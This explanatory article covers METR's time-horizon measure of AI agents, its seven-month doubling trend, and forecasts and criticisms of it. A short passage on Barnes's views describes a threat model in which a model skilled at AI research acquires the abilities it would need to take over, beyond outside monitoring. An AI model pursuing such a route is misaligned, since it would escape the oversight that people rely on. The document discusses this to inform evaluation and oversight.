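# METR's AI time-horizon trend and Beth Barnes's reading of it for AI timelines

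## How METR measured the seven-month doubling, March 2025

The time horizon measures the capability of AI agents in units of human working time. Agents are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line, so that they can take many steps towards a goal. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need to complete it, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success according to a fitted curve. In March 2025 the evaluation nonprofit METR reported that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters took an interest because they could extend a steady doubling to tasks that take a day or a month, and ask when AI could take over AI research itself.

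METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tests AI models for abilities that could lead to catastrophe. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and announced its new name and independence on 4 December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Beth Barnes founded it and is its chief executive. Her METR staff page, *Beth Barnes*, lists earlier work with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, and at OpenAI on safety targets and ways of overseeing models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which Barnes co-authored, sets out the time-horizon method and the trend.

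METR was trying to fix a problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions normally used to compare models. Models do badly on a new benchmark at first, then improve until they reach the maximum score. David Rein, another co-author, described the consequence in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Anyone who wanted to compare the AI of 2017 with that of 2025 had to take an easy old benchmark and a hard new one and roughly estimate the gap between them. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both on the same scale.

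In its launch post of 19 March, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR also asked why the models of that time beat experts on most exam-style questions yet could not reliably do the job of a remote assistant. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill for any one step. If that is right, task length is a sensible thing to measure.

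### Tasks, people and runs

The March 2025 task set, TH1, has 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take one to 30 seconds. One very short task is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. A 56-minute task is to infer conversion rules from examples and write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. One eight-hour task is to write custom GPU code that speeds up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

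METR added the very short tasks after its first trend line proved too sensitive to the choice of models. Using only HCAST and RE-Bench, and nine models from 2023 and 2024, the researchers found a doubling time of about six months, but this dropped to about three months when they kept only the 2024 models. They needed a longer record, but the models of 2019 and 2020 could not do any task that takes a person more than a minute. So they wrote tasks that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had some chance of passing, and finished writing them before running any model on them, to avoid tailoring the tasks to the results.

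Unlike much real work, all 170 tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark every one of them. Each is also meant to be a coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, as METR explains on its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR paid skilled people, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The baseliners worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years' experience on average. They used the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks with a purpose-built web app, because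 the ordinary setup adds seconds of overhead, which would distort the time for a two-second task. The researchers estimated human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks because they had none from a successful attempt.

METR measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts much less than an ordinary average. It excluded failed attempts because the payment scheme made it worthwhile for baseliners to guess quickly or give up and move on to a more promising task, so many failures had little to do with the task's difficulty. But baseliners often failed more than half the time on the longer tasks, and excluding those attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, which would understate what the models can do. When METR applied the time-horizon calculation to the baseliners themselves, their horizon was about 1.5 hours,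 although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers that figure artificially low, but it is still a reason not to equate an agent that has an eight-hour horizon with a professional who has eight hours.

Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, raised a different worry with Rein. Solving a simple differential equation seems harder than multiplying two-digit numbers, yet someone who knows how to solve it may take no longer than someone else takes to multiply. Rein replied that this was partly intentional, because many benchmarks already measure how rare an ability is among people. METR wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he admitted that this idea is hard to define.

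In the revised paper, Kwa and colleagues tested 16 models, 12 of which were at the frontier when released, with about eight runs per model on each task. Most models used a basic scaffold, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. A program scored each run, and the researchers converted every score to pass or fail. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, the pass mark represents human performance. On RE-Bench, it is the average score people had reached after seven to nine hours. GPT-2 could not operate the scaffold, so the researchers gave it zero on every task outside SWAA, reasoning that the much stronger GPT-3 had also scored zero on those tasks.

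### From pass rates to a time horizon

The longer a task takes people, the less often models complete it. In METR's launch post the best models succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. Across the whole set, the logarithm of human time accounts for roughly four-fifths of the variation in average success rate between tasks. The paper turns this pattern into one number per agent by fitting a curve:

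p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a given task, and t is the task's length in human time. For each agent, the fit estimates h, the 50% time horizon, and β, the steepness of the curve, which controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 1/2, which is why h is the 50% time horizon.

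METR borrowed the form of the equation from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests. That theory estimates a question's difficulty from how test-takers do on it, but METR based difficulty on the human times instead, so one agent's horizon does not depend on which other agents were tested. METR also grouped similar tasks into families and weighted each task in a family of n by 1/√n, to keep large families from dominating the result.

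For example, an agent with h = 110 minutes and β = 0.86, a value chosen for illustration, should have about a 75% chance of completing a 30-minute task. Using natural logarithms, log 110 − log 30 is about 1.30, multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.12, and σ(1.12) is about 0.75. For an eight-hour task, the difference is −1.47, the product is −1.27 and the chance of success is about 22%. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55, so the chance of success falls gradually, with no sudden drop at 110 minutes.

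The same curve yields horizons at other success rates. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the 80% time horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which in the illustration comes to 22 minutes, a fifth of the 50% figure. This ratio is realistic, since the 80% time horizons in the revised paper are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The agent in the illustration sometimes finishes a two-hour task but still fails one time in five on 22-minute tasks. METR does not report a 99% time horizon, because measuring it would require far more tasks, almost none of them faulty.

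The two hours in a two-hour time horizon express a task's difficulty as the time a person needs to do it. People often misread the figure as how long an agent can run on its own. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer steps, look up less and often write the code in one go. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

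The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always completes about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails another third, and gets results that vary from run to run on the rest.

A curve with two adjustable numbers is a simplification, and later work has shown where it fits poorly. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. The model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had only improved. Odd failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint towards longer tasks. METR also found a mistake in its code, a penalty term that made all the curves slightly too shallow.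 Removing it in March 2026 lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected early ones less.

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the equation's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they allowed the relationship to curve and found that difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

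### The trend from 2019 to 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's 50% time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In the revised paper, the horizon rises from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or between 11 and 12 doublings. An exponential curve fits the data well (R² of at least 0.96), while linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly.

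The figures differ somewhat between the first version of the paper and the revision, which included o3 in the data. The first version had the same title as the launch post, and the revision added "Software" to it. Kwa and colleagues published the paper under the new title in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| | First version, March 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: about 50 minutes in the abstract, 59 in the text | o3: about 110 minutes |
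| Doubling time, 2019–2025 | 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249) | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) |
| Doubling time of the 80% time horizon | 213 days | 204 days |
| Doubling time, 2023–2025 models, without SWAA | 191 days | 172 days |
| Doubling time, 2024 models only | 104 days | 143 days |

The intervals come from a bootstrap. The researchers randomly resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times, and refitted everything each time to see how much the result varied.

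The doubling time is much more certain than any one model's horizon, which is typically uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. Tasks that take people equally long vary a great deal in how hard they are for AI. If METR picked unusually hard ones, every model's horizon would be too low, and the line would shift down without changing its slope. Such an error also has a limited effect on forecasts. If all the measured horizons are twice their true length, any milestone arrives one doubling later, or about seven months. METR estimated that a tenfold error would shift the date by around two years. One of the paper's main authors, in a January post for METR (2026) on the metric's limits, wrote that it makes no real difference whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, since the slope is much the same.

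This defence covers errors that affect all tasks alike. An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line, and in the same post the author relays such a concern from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so if the researchers' estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The author replies that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so such an error would not change the overall doubling time by much. This is persuasive for the six-year trend but less so for the last year or two, where the result depends on a few long tasks.

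Progress seemed to speed up in the last year or two of the data. In the paper's first version, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sat above the long-run trend line, but METR found the gap hard to distinguish from noise. Adding o3 strengthened the case. It was far enough above the line that chance would rarely explain it (p = 0.006), and the gap remained under a different scoring method. METR therefore wrote in the revised abstract that the trend may have accelerated since 2024, but still called the evidence thin because it rested on so few models. METR suggested one possible cause, a newer style of training that rewards models for completing long sequences of actions. It thought this training was more likely to keep raising the growth rate than to produce a one-time gain that runs out.

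Nguyen and Fithian's later finding gives some reason for caution here. Between late 2023 and the end of 2024, the best models' horizon rose from about nine minutes (a version of GPT-4) to 39 minutes (o1), and most of that increase is in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Part of the 2024 speed-up may therefore come from the scale more than from improvement in the models. The same cannot be true of o3, whose horizon is well beyond that range.

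In March 2025 METR committed only to a range of one to four doublings of the time horizon a year. Forecasts depend a good deal on which rate is used. When METR fitted the trend to 2024 and 2025 data alone, its estimate of when AI could do month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier.

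## What Barnes and her colleagues inferred about AI timelines, 2025 to mid-2026

Kwa and colleagues extended the seven-month trend to a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because of an argument by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who in 2023 proposed grading AI systems by the length of the tasks on which they outperform most knowledgeable people. Ngo argued that a system able to do this for month-long tasks would have to surpass people at building large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They also chose it because new employees take roughly a month to settle in and start producing value, so an agent with that horizon might learn how a company works, as a new employee does. The paper's forecast is narrower than Ngo's idea because it covers only software and research tasks.

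The date can be calculated from the longest horizon in March 2025, which was about 50 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic that February. A working month is 10,020 minutes, about 200 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 7.6 times (log₂ 200) to reach it. At seven months per doubling, this takes about 53 months, until around August 2029. At four months per doubling, roughly the pace among 2024 models, it takes about 31 months, until around September 2027. Both dates are for a 50% success rate. Horizons at 80% are four to six times shorter, so reaching one month at that rate takes another 2 to 2.6 doublings, or 14 to 18 more months at the slower pace and eight to ten at the faster one.

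METR's own central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. On the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability falls in 2027 or even late 2026, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based on only seven models. These ranges come from the same kind of resampling as the doubling-time intervals, with added noise in the human times and varied statistical settings. They assume that the tasks represent real work and that the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues warned that most of their uncertainty comes from doubts about those two assumptions, which the error bars don't include. They thought AI's contribution to AI research would probably speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down.

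### Barnes's 80,000 Hours interview

Barnes gave her own reading of the trend in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which was recorded before METR published the paper and released in June 2025. Her figures were less precise than the paper's. She put the doubling time at about six months, with a range of three months to a year depending on noise and choice of method, and the best models' horizon at "maybe" two hours, more than twice the published figure. She also suspected that tasks a program can score are easier for models than ordinary work, so 15 minutes on METR's tasks might correspond to five minutes on more representative ones. If that threefold gap stayed constant, models would reach any milestone about 11 months later, given the seven-month doubling time.

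She cared about task length mainly because of what it implied for AI R&D. She considered automating that research "approximately sufficient and approximately necessary" for the most dangerous outcomes. It is roughly sufficient because a company could quickly reach capabilities that nobody is prepared for, with no outside monitoring. It is roughly necessary because the first dangerous models will probably lack some abilities they would need to take over, and a model that is good at AI research could acquire them. Tests that had found those abilities missing would then no longer be reassuring.

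The interview's best-known timeline began with its host, Rob Wiblin, who had been assuming that within seven years AI would set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. He said two years would not surprise him. Barnes replied that both numbers seemed very reasonable. She added that in seven years models should be able to do a year's work by a person with expertise in every relevant field, and do it much faster. This is close to a plain extrapolation of the time-horizon trend. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 11.2 doublings from 50 minutes, which takes about six and a half years at seven months per doubling.

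Wiblin later summed up by saying that two years would not be at all surprising, and that this alarmed him. Barnes agreed on both points, though she said that as a scientist she wanted to add caveats to the horizon and the doubling time. She herself offered odds on still shorter timelines, calling a 1% chance within six to nine months "pretty plausible". She was describing how early it could happen rather than giving a median forecast, because she thought decisions should depend on whether people can confidently rule the possibility out. She expected most people to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner is not worth even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation.

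Barnes's proposals for oversight follow from the worry about research inside companies. AI developers mostly test a model before releasing it to the public, but by the time of release a company may already have used it to build a stronger one. Barnes wanted developers to assess the risks earlier, before a large training run and before staff start using the model. She also suggested placing outside evaluators on companies' testing teams, and wanted companies to keep models' written reasoning readable by people. METR had once designed its proposals around keeping the total risk of catastrophe below 1%. By the time of the interview, she thought the world was not on course for that, and that basic measures that might lower the risk from 30% to 20% deserved more attention. She gave roughly even odds that things would go broadly well, and counted among the bad outcomes futures that lose most of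 their potential value without an obvious disaster for people alive today.

### What she kept and what she qualified in 2026

Barnes discussed the subject again in May 2026, when she and Rein appeared on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The host, Tim Scarfe, remembered her telling Wiblin that AI could improve itself within two years, and asked her how that could happen. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited transcript of the episode, she gives a low single-digit percentage chance of it happening in 2026. She called this very unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out, and did not name a year in which she expects it. Her estimate is close to the one she gave in 2025 for the following six to nine months. She still thought such risks deserve attention, as a 1% chance of a terminal illness would.

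The route she described starts with faster progress on tasks where a model can try things and see whether its score improves. The same abilities might then prove useful for messier work, once developers learn how to draw them out. AI could next make improvements that people already know how to make but find too laborious.

Barnes's confident claims were much narrower. She agreed that the evidence is strongest for technical tasks that an agent can do from a terminal, that need little background knowledge, and that are easy to check. Her examples were rebuilding a piece of software, where the score is the share of tests passed, and making code run faster. She was much less sure what this means for economically useful work, or for tasks where checking the result is expensive. She did not put much trust in any exact time horizon, and thought some people were definitely reading too much into the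 graph.

Barnes argued that a ten-hour horizon doesn't let AI take over jobs made up of ten-hour tasks. If a new employee needs a month of training before working independently, she said, the job's real horizon is a month, and the agent has to be highly reliable at that length. By the earlier arithmetic, AI reaches even 80% reliability on month-long tasks in late 2030 or early 2031 on the seven-month trend. Discussing Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, Rein similarly said that a task that takes him 12 hours in his job might take an outside contractor weeks, because the contractor lacks the context.

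Barnes also objected to reading a 50% horizon as a 50% chance of success on every task. On almost all tasks, she said, a model either always succeeds or always fails. GPT-5's results were more mixed, but users can still often learn which tasks to give a model.

Rein adds in the transcript that some models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, depend more on METR's metric than they should. The group predicts, among other things, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In 2026 it reported that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group had switched to METR's newer task set, TH1.1. Revisions to METR's measurements can therefore change prominent forecasts even when the forecasters' other assumptions stay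 the same.

### How far her colleagues differed

In his September 2025 interview on AXRP, Rein had offered a 40-hour horizon as a rough warning level. He said METR would be a lot more concerned at that point, because it would be at least plausible to delegate weeks of work to AI and speed up AI research considerably. With low confidence, he thought the four-month doubling time was now the better guide. Starting from GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, the horizon would reach 40 hours around the end of 2026 at that pace, or in early 2028 if it doubled every seven months. Rein had become less sure of the 40-hour threshold after a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, because the result suggested that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

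Late in 2025, when the longest measured horizon was two hours and 42 minutes, a METR employee informally asked colleagues to predict the longest horizon by the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32, which implies a median a little over 20 hours. Reaching 20 hours by then requires a doubling about every four and a half months, so staff were already expecting growth near the faster trend. Only 10 to 12 people answered each question, and their estimates assumed that METR would still be reporting a comparable figure.

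Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who was working at METR by March 2026, published a similar estimate on 14 January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative". She expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if a horizon that long could be measured.

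Her estimate for AI research barely moved, although her expected time horizon had risen fourfold. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI R&D would be nearly fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and see progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. Other forecasters had told her that 10% seemed a bit high. In the March post on Planned Obsolescence she wrote that it felt about right again, and that automation was much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026. She changed her estimate little because she thinks research needs judgement and creativity that models still lack. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an outside forecast, shows a wider gap between progress on software tasks and the automation of research. It predicts horizons of years to decades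 by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but gives a slightly under 30% chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa, the time-horizon paper's lead author, modeled when AI will automate its own development. His model simplifies the AI Futures Project's model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for more than 99% automation of AI R&D is late 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times higher. Kwa concluded that existing trends would probably produce extremely powerful AI even without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, which drive the original model's faster scenarios. The late-2032 median is compatible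 with Cotra's 10% for 2026, since a forecast can have that median and still give 10% to a much earlier date. On a later 2026 post about AI speeding up its own development, Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

### From long software tasks to automated research

Even a month-long horizon would not by itself mean that AI can automate AI research. Several other things would have to be true, and the time-horizon graph gives evidence about few of them.

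| Condition for automating AI research | Does the graph test it? |
|---|---|
| Agents can do month-long, self-contained software tasks | Only up to the longest tasks in the set; beyond that it is extrapolation |
| They do as well when the goal is vague and no program can mark the result | No |
| They can choose promising questions and experiments | Slightly, through the seven eight-hour RE-Bench tasks |
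| They are reliable and can learn a job's context over months | No |
| Extra AI labour speeds up research even when computing power is scarce | No |

Cotra questioned whether agents need very long horizons. Most month-long projects can be divided among several people, unlike an hour of debugging. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and divide a project of any size among the rest. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. But if it mostly works, AI could take on very large software projects well before its measured horizon reaches their length.

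Barnes was more optimistic than Cotra about models' research judgement. In 2025 she suggested, as a "hot take", that generating ideas might be a strength of models. Much research applies a method already used elsewhere, and models have read far more papers than any person. One METR task asks for the best settings for a training run too large to try out. Models did not always do well on it, but they were much better than people at guessing roughly the right number. In 2026 Barnes added that to do well on an eight-hour machine-learning task with unusual constraints, an agent has to decide which approaches are worth pursuing. Success on such a task is fairly weak evidence of good judgement, because an agent can also score well by trying more things quickly, and Barnes said that models currently rely on this more than people do. She also accepted that research ideas are harder to check than code,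 which makes them harder to train on.

One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether companies might automate research labour only to find that computing power had been the main constraint. Barnes agreed that computing power is a key bottleneck, and that automation makes it tighter because automated researchers need chips too. But she saw many ways to use cheap labour to get more out of the same chips, such as writing faster low-level code, building better training tasks and stopping unpromising experiments early. She gave an example from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast low-level code. Models on its public leaderboard had achieved speed-ups of only 1% to 5%. After a METR researcher spent four weeks improving the setup, models roughly doubled the speed, at a cost of about $30 a task, compared with hundreds of dollars for a person.

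Rein was less sure that such gains would be enough. He said on AXRP that research might depend so heavily on computing power and data that even a workforce several orders of magnitude larger would remain stuck. A longer time horizon cannot settle this disagreement, because it measures what one agent can do on a task, not how much a company gains from running thousands of agents.

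## Objections to extrapolating the trend, and the replies

A forecast based on METR's graph can fail in several ways. The slope may be wrong, so that horizons double faster or slower than METR reports. The level may be wrong, so that every reported horizon is too long or too short. Or both may be right for METR's tasks but a poor guide to ordinary work. The further ahead the forecast reaches, the more an error in the slope matters compared with an error in the level.

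### The tasks are unlike real work

Nathan Witkin makes the broadest case against the measurement in *Against the METR graph*, a 2026 essay in the AI publication Transformer. Witkin starts from limitations that METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, which rules out much open-ended work. The agent never has to deal with other agents, few tasks limit its resources or punish a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

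Witkin also argues that the way METR collected its human times makes tasks look longer, and agents more capable, than they are. METR found its HCAST baseliners mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and used about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more, and only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and saw that, on the shorter tasks, people spent 25–75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

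He also suspects that models have seen some of the answers, since about a third of the full HCAST set has public solutions. METR checked this in its March 2026 note by recalculating horizons without the public tasks. Most changed by only 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to a little over seven. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the model was simply good at optimisation problems. Leaked answers don't seem to explain the trend, though removing a handful of tasks cut the leading model's horizon by about 40%.

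Kwa and colleagues tested realism more directly by scoring the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness, using 16 features of difficult real work such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out that no model in the paper exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half, and thinks METR should have made that its main result. But success rose at a similar rate on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. This is useful evidence about the trend's slope, although even METR's messiest tasks are scored automatically.

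METR usually replies to doubts about how long its tasks take humans by saying that errors in these times shift all horizons alike and leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin objects that very short tasks take almost anyone the same time, but specialists might finish the long ones much faster than METR's baseliners did, which would make the trend less steep. As a rough calculation, suppose specialists are no faster on the shortest tasks but ten times faster on tasks at the level of o3. The 3,300-fold rise from GPT-2 to o3 would become 330-fold, and the doubling time would grow from about seven months to nine and a half. The extrapolation would also start from a horizon ten times shorter, so a one-month horizon in specialists' time would arrive in early 2033 instead of 2029.

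METR's limited evidence on the size of the gap comes from a small set of fixes to its own code, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. If maintainers are the right comparison, milestones arrive 16 to 29 months later on the seven-month trend.

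Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. The doubling time there was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks, so at face value progress was faster on the more realistic work. The researchers suspected the benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code and may be too low for easy tasks in particular. That would make early models' horizons too short and exaggerate growth. Witkin describes the same kind of uneven error, but in the opposite direction. To explain the gap, the error would have to be large enough to halve the doubling time.

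METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software. According to Kwa's January 2026 note for METR, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. If horizons double every seven months, that gap puts visual computer use three to four years behind software. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the trends in other domains as similarly exponential.

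The measure hardly works in some areas. Human time was a poor predictor of AI success on video-understanding tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not predict success either, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

In a comment on Transformer, Witkin argued that the other benchmarks in the cross-domain results share METR's faults, often rely on guessed human times, and are ones AI companies train their models to do well on. He is right that these results are not independent confirmation, but they do make it less likely that the trend is a product of METR's particular baseliners.

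Automatic marking is a separate problem, because code can pass every test and still be unacceptable. METR later reported that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Even so, accounting for such rejections could shorten time horizons by much more than a factor of two. If reviewers rejected half the passing work at every task length, no agent could succeed more than 50% of the time at any length.

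In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described later results that pointed towards a speed-up, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. The trial measured people working with AI, so it doesn't contradict the time horizons of agents working alone, but it does show that nobody can infer a productivity gain from the graph. Kwa's note makes a similar point: converting a horizon into a research speed-up requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking.

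This objection is strongest against generalising from METR's tasks to real work. It also gives good reason to think the measured time horizons are too high for jobs that depend on knowing a codebase or an organisation. It is a plausible objection to the trend's slope too, but nobody has yet timed enough specialists on long tasks to test that.

### Half the time is not reliable enough

Many uses of AI need far better than even odds. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out what the 50% horizon implies for higher success rates. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive decay follows the same rule. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

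S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Each additional horizon length halves the chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 25% on a four-hour task and 12.5% on a six-hour one. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice to finish a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

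The horizon at any success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. Ord combined this formula with the seven-month doubling time to estimate how long the horizon at each success rate would take to reach the current 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is two hours | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 39 minutes | 1 year |
| 90% | 1/7 | 18 minutes | 2 years |
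| 99% | 1/70 | 1 minute 44 seconds | 4 years |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 10 seconds | 6 years |

METR's measured 80% horizons are somewhat shorter than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 59-minute 50% horizon, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was about 70 minutes and whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. Part of that gap comes from the steepness of the curve METR fitted to the model's results. When METR gave all models' curves the same steepness, which better predicted results on unseen tasks, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

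The absolute lengths of the 80% time horizons are still disputed. METR's alternative curves raised them by up to 100%, whereas Jonas Moss concluded in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that they were about ten times too long.

At a 99% success rate, the choice of curve matters more than the data. For the illustrative agent from earlier, with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes and a steepness of 0.86, METR's logistic formula gives a 99% horizon of about 32 seconds and Ord's gives 96 seconds, although the two curves are much closer around 50%. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would reach only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

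Ord thought his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he did not run a formal comparison. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared similar curves on a set of mathematical programming problems. The curves gave similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

A good fit doesn't establish why agents fail. Ord suggested that long tasks contain many steps, that failing any one step means failing the task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. METR's review of failed runs shows some improvement in recovering from mistakes. In 12 of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in two of 32. o1's most common fault was giving up too early.

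Repeated runs also count against the idea that failure is mostly bad luck along the way. If it were, the same agent would often pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an agent's runs on a task all had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent and followed METR's curve. Much of the 50% success rate therefore reflects which tasks an agent can do, as Barnes has argued. Ord allows for this, since he notes that some tasks may carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others. Someone who learns which tasks suit an agent can get better reliability than the headline figure, but this is little help with a new kind of task whose result is hard to check.

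People seem to fail in a different pattern. METR's baseliners succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and still on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction for the latter as 6.25%, but his formula gives 0.4%, so the contrast is greater than he says. One reason may be that people are better at correcting their mistakes. The group also mixed stronger and weaker baseliners, and the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

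*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the same human results to argue that a fixed 50% threshold is too demanding. It measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the baseliners, and finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. That result depends heavily on the baseliners' failures, many of which METR attributes to its payment scheme.

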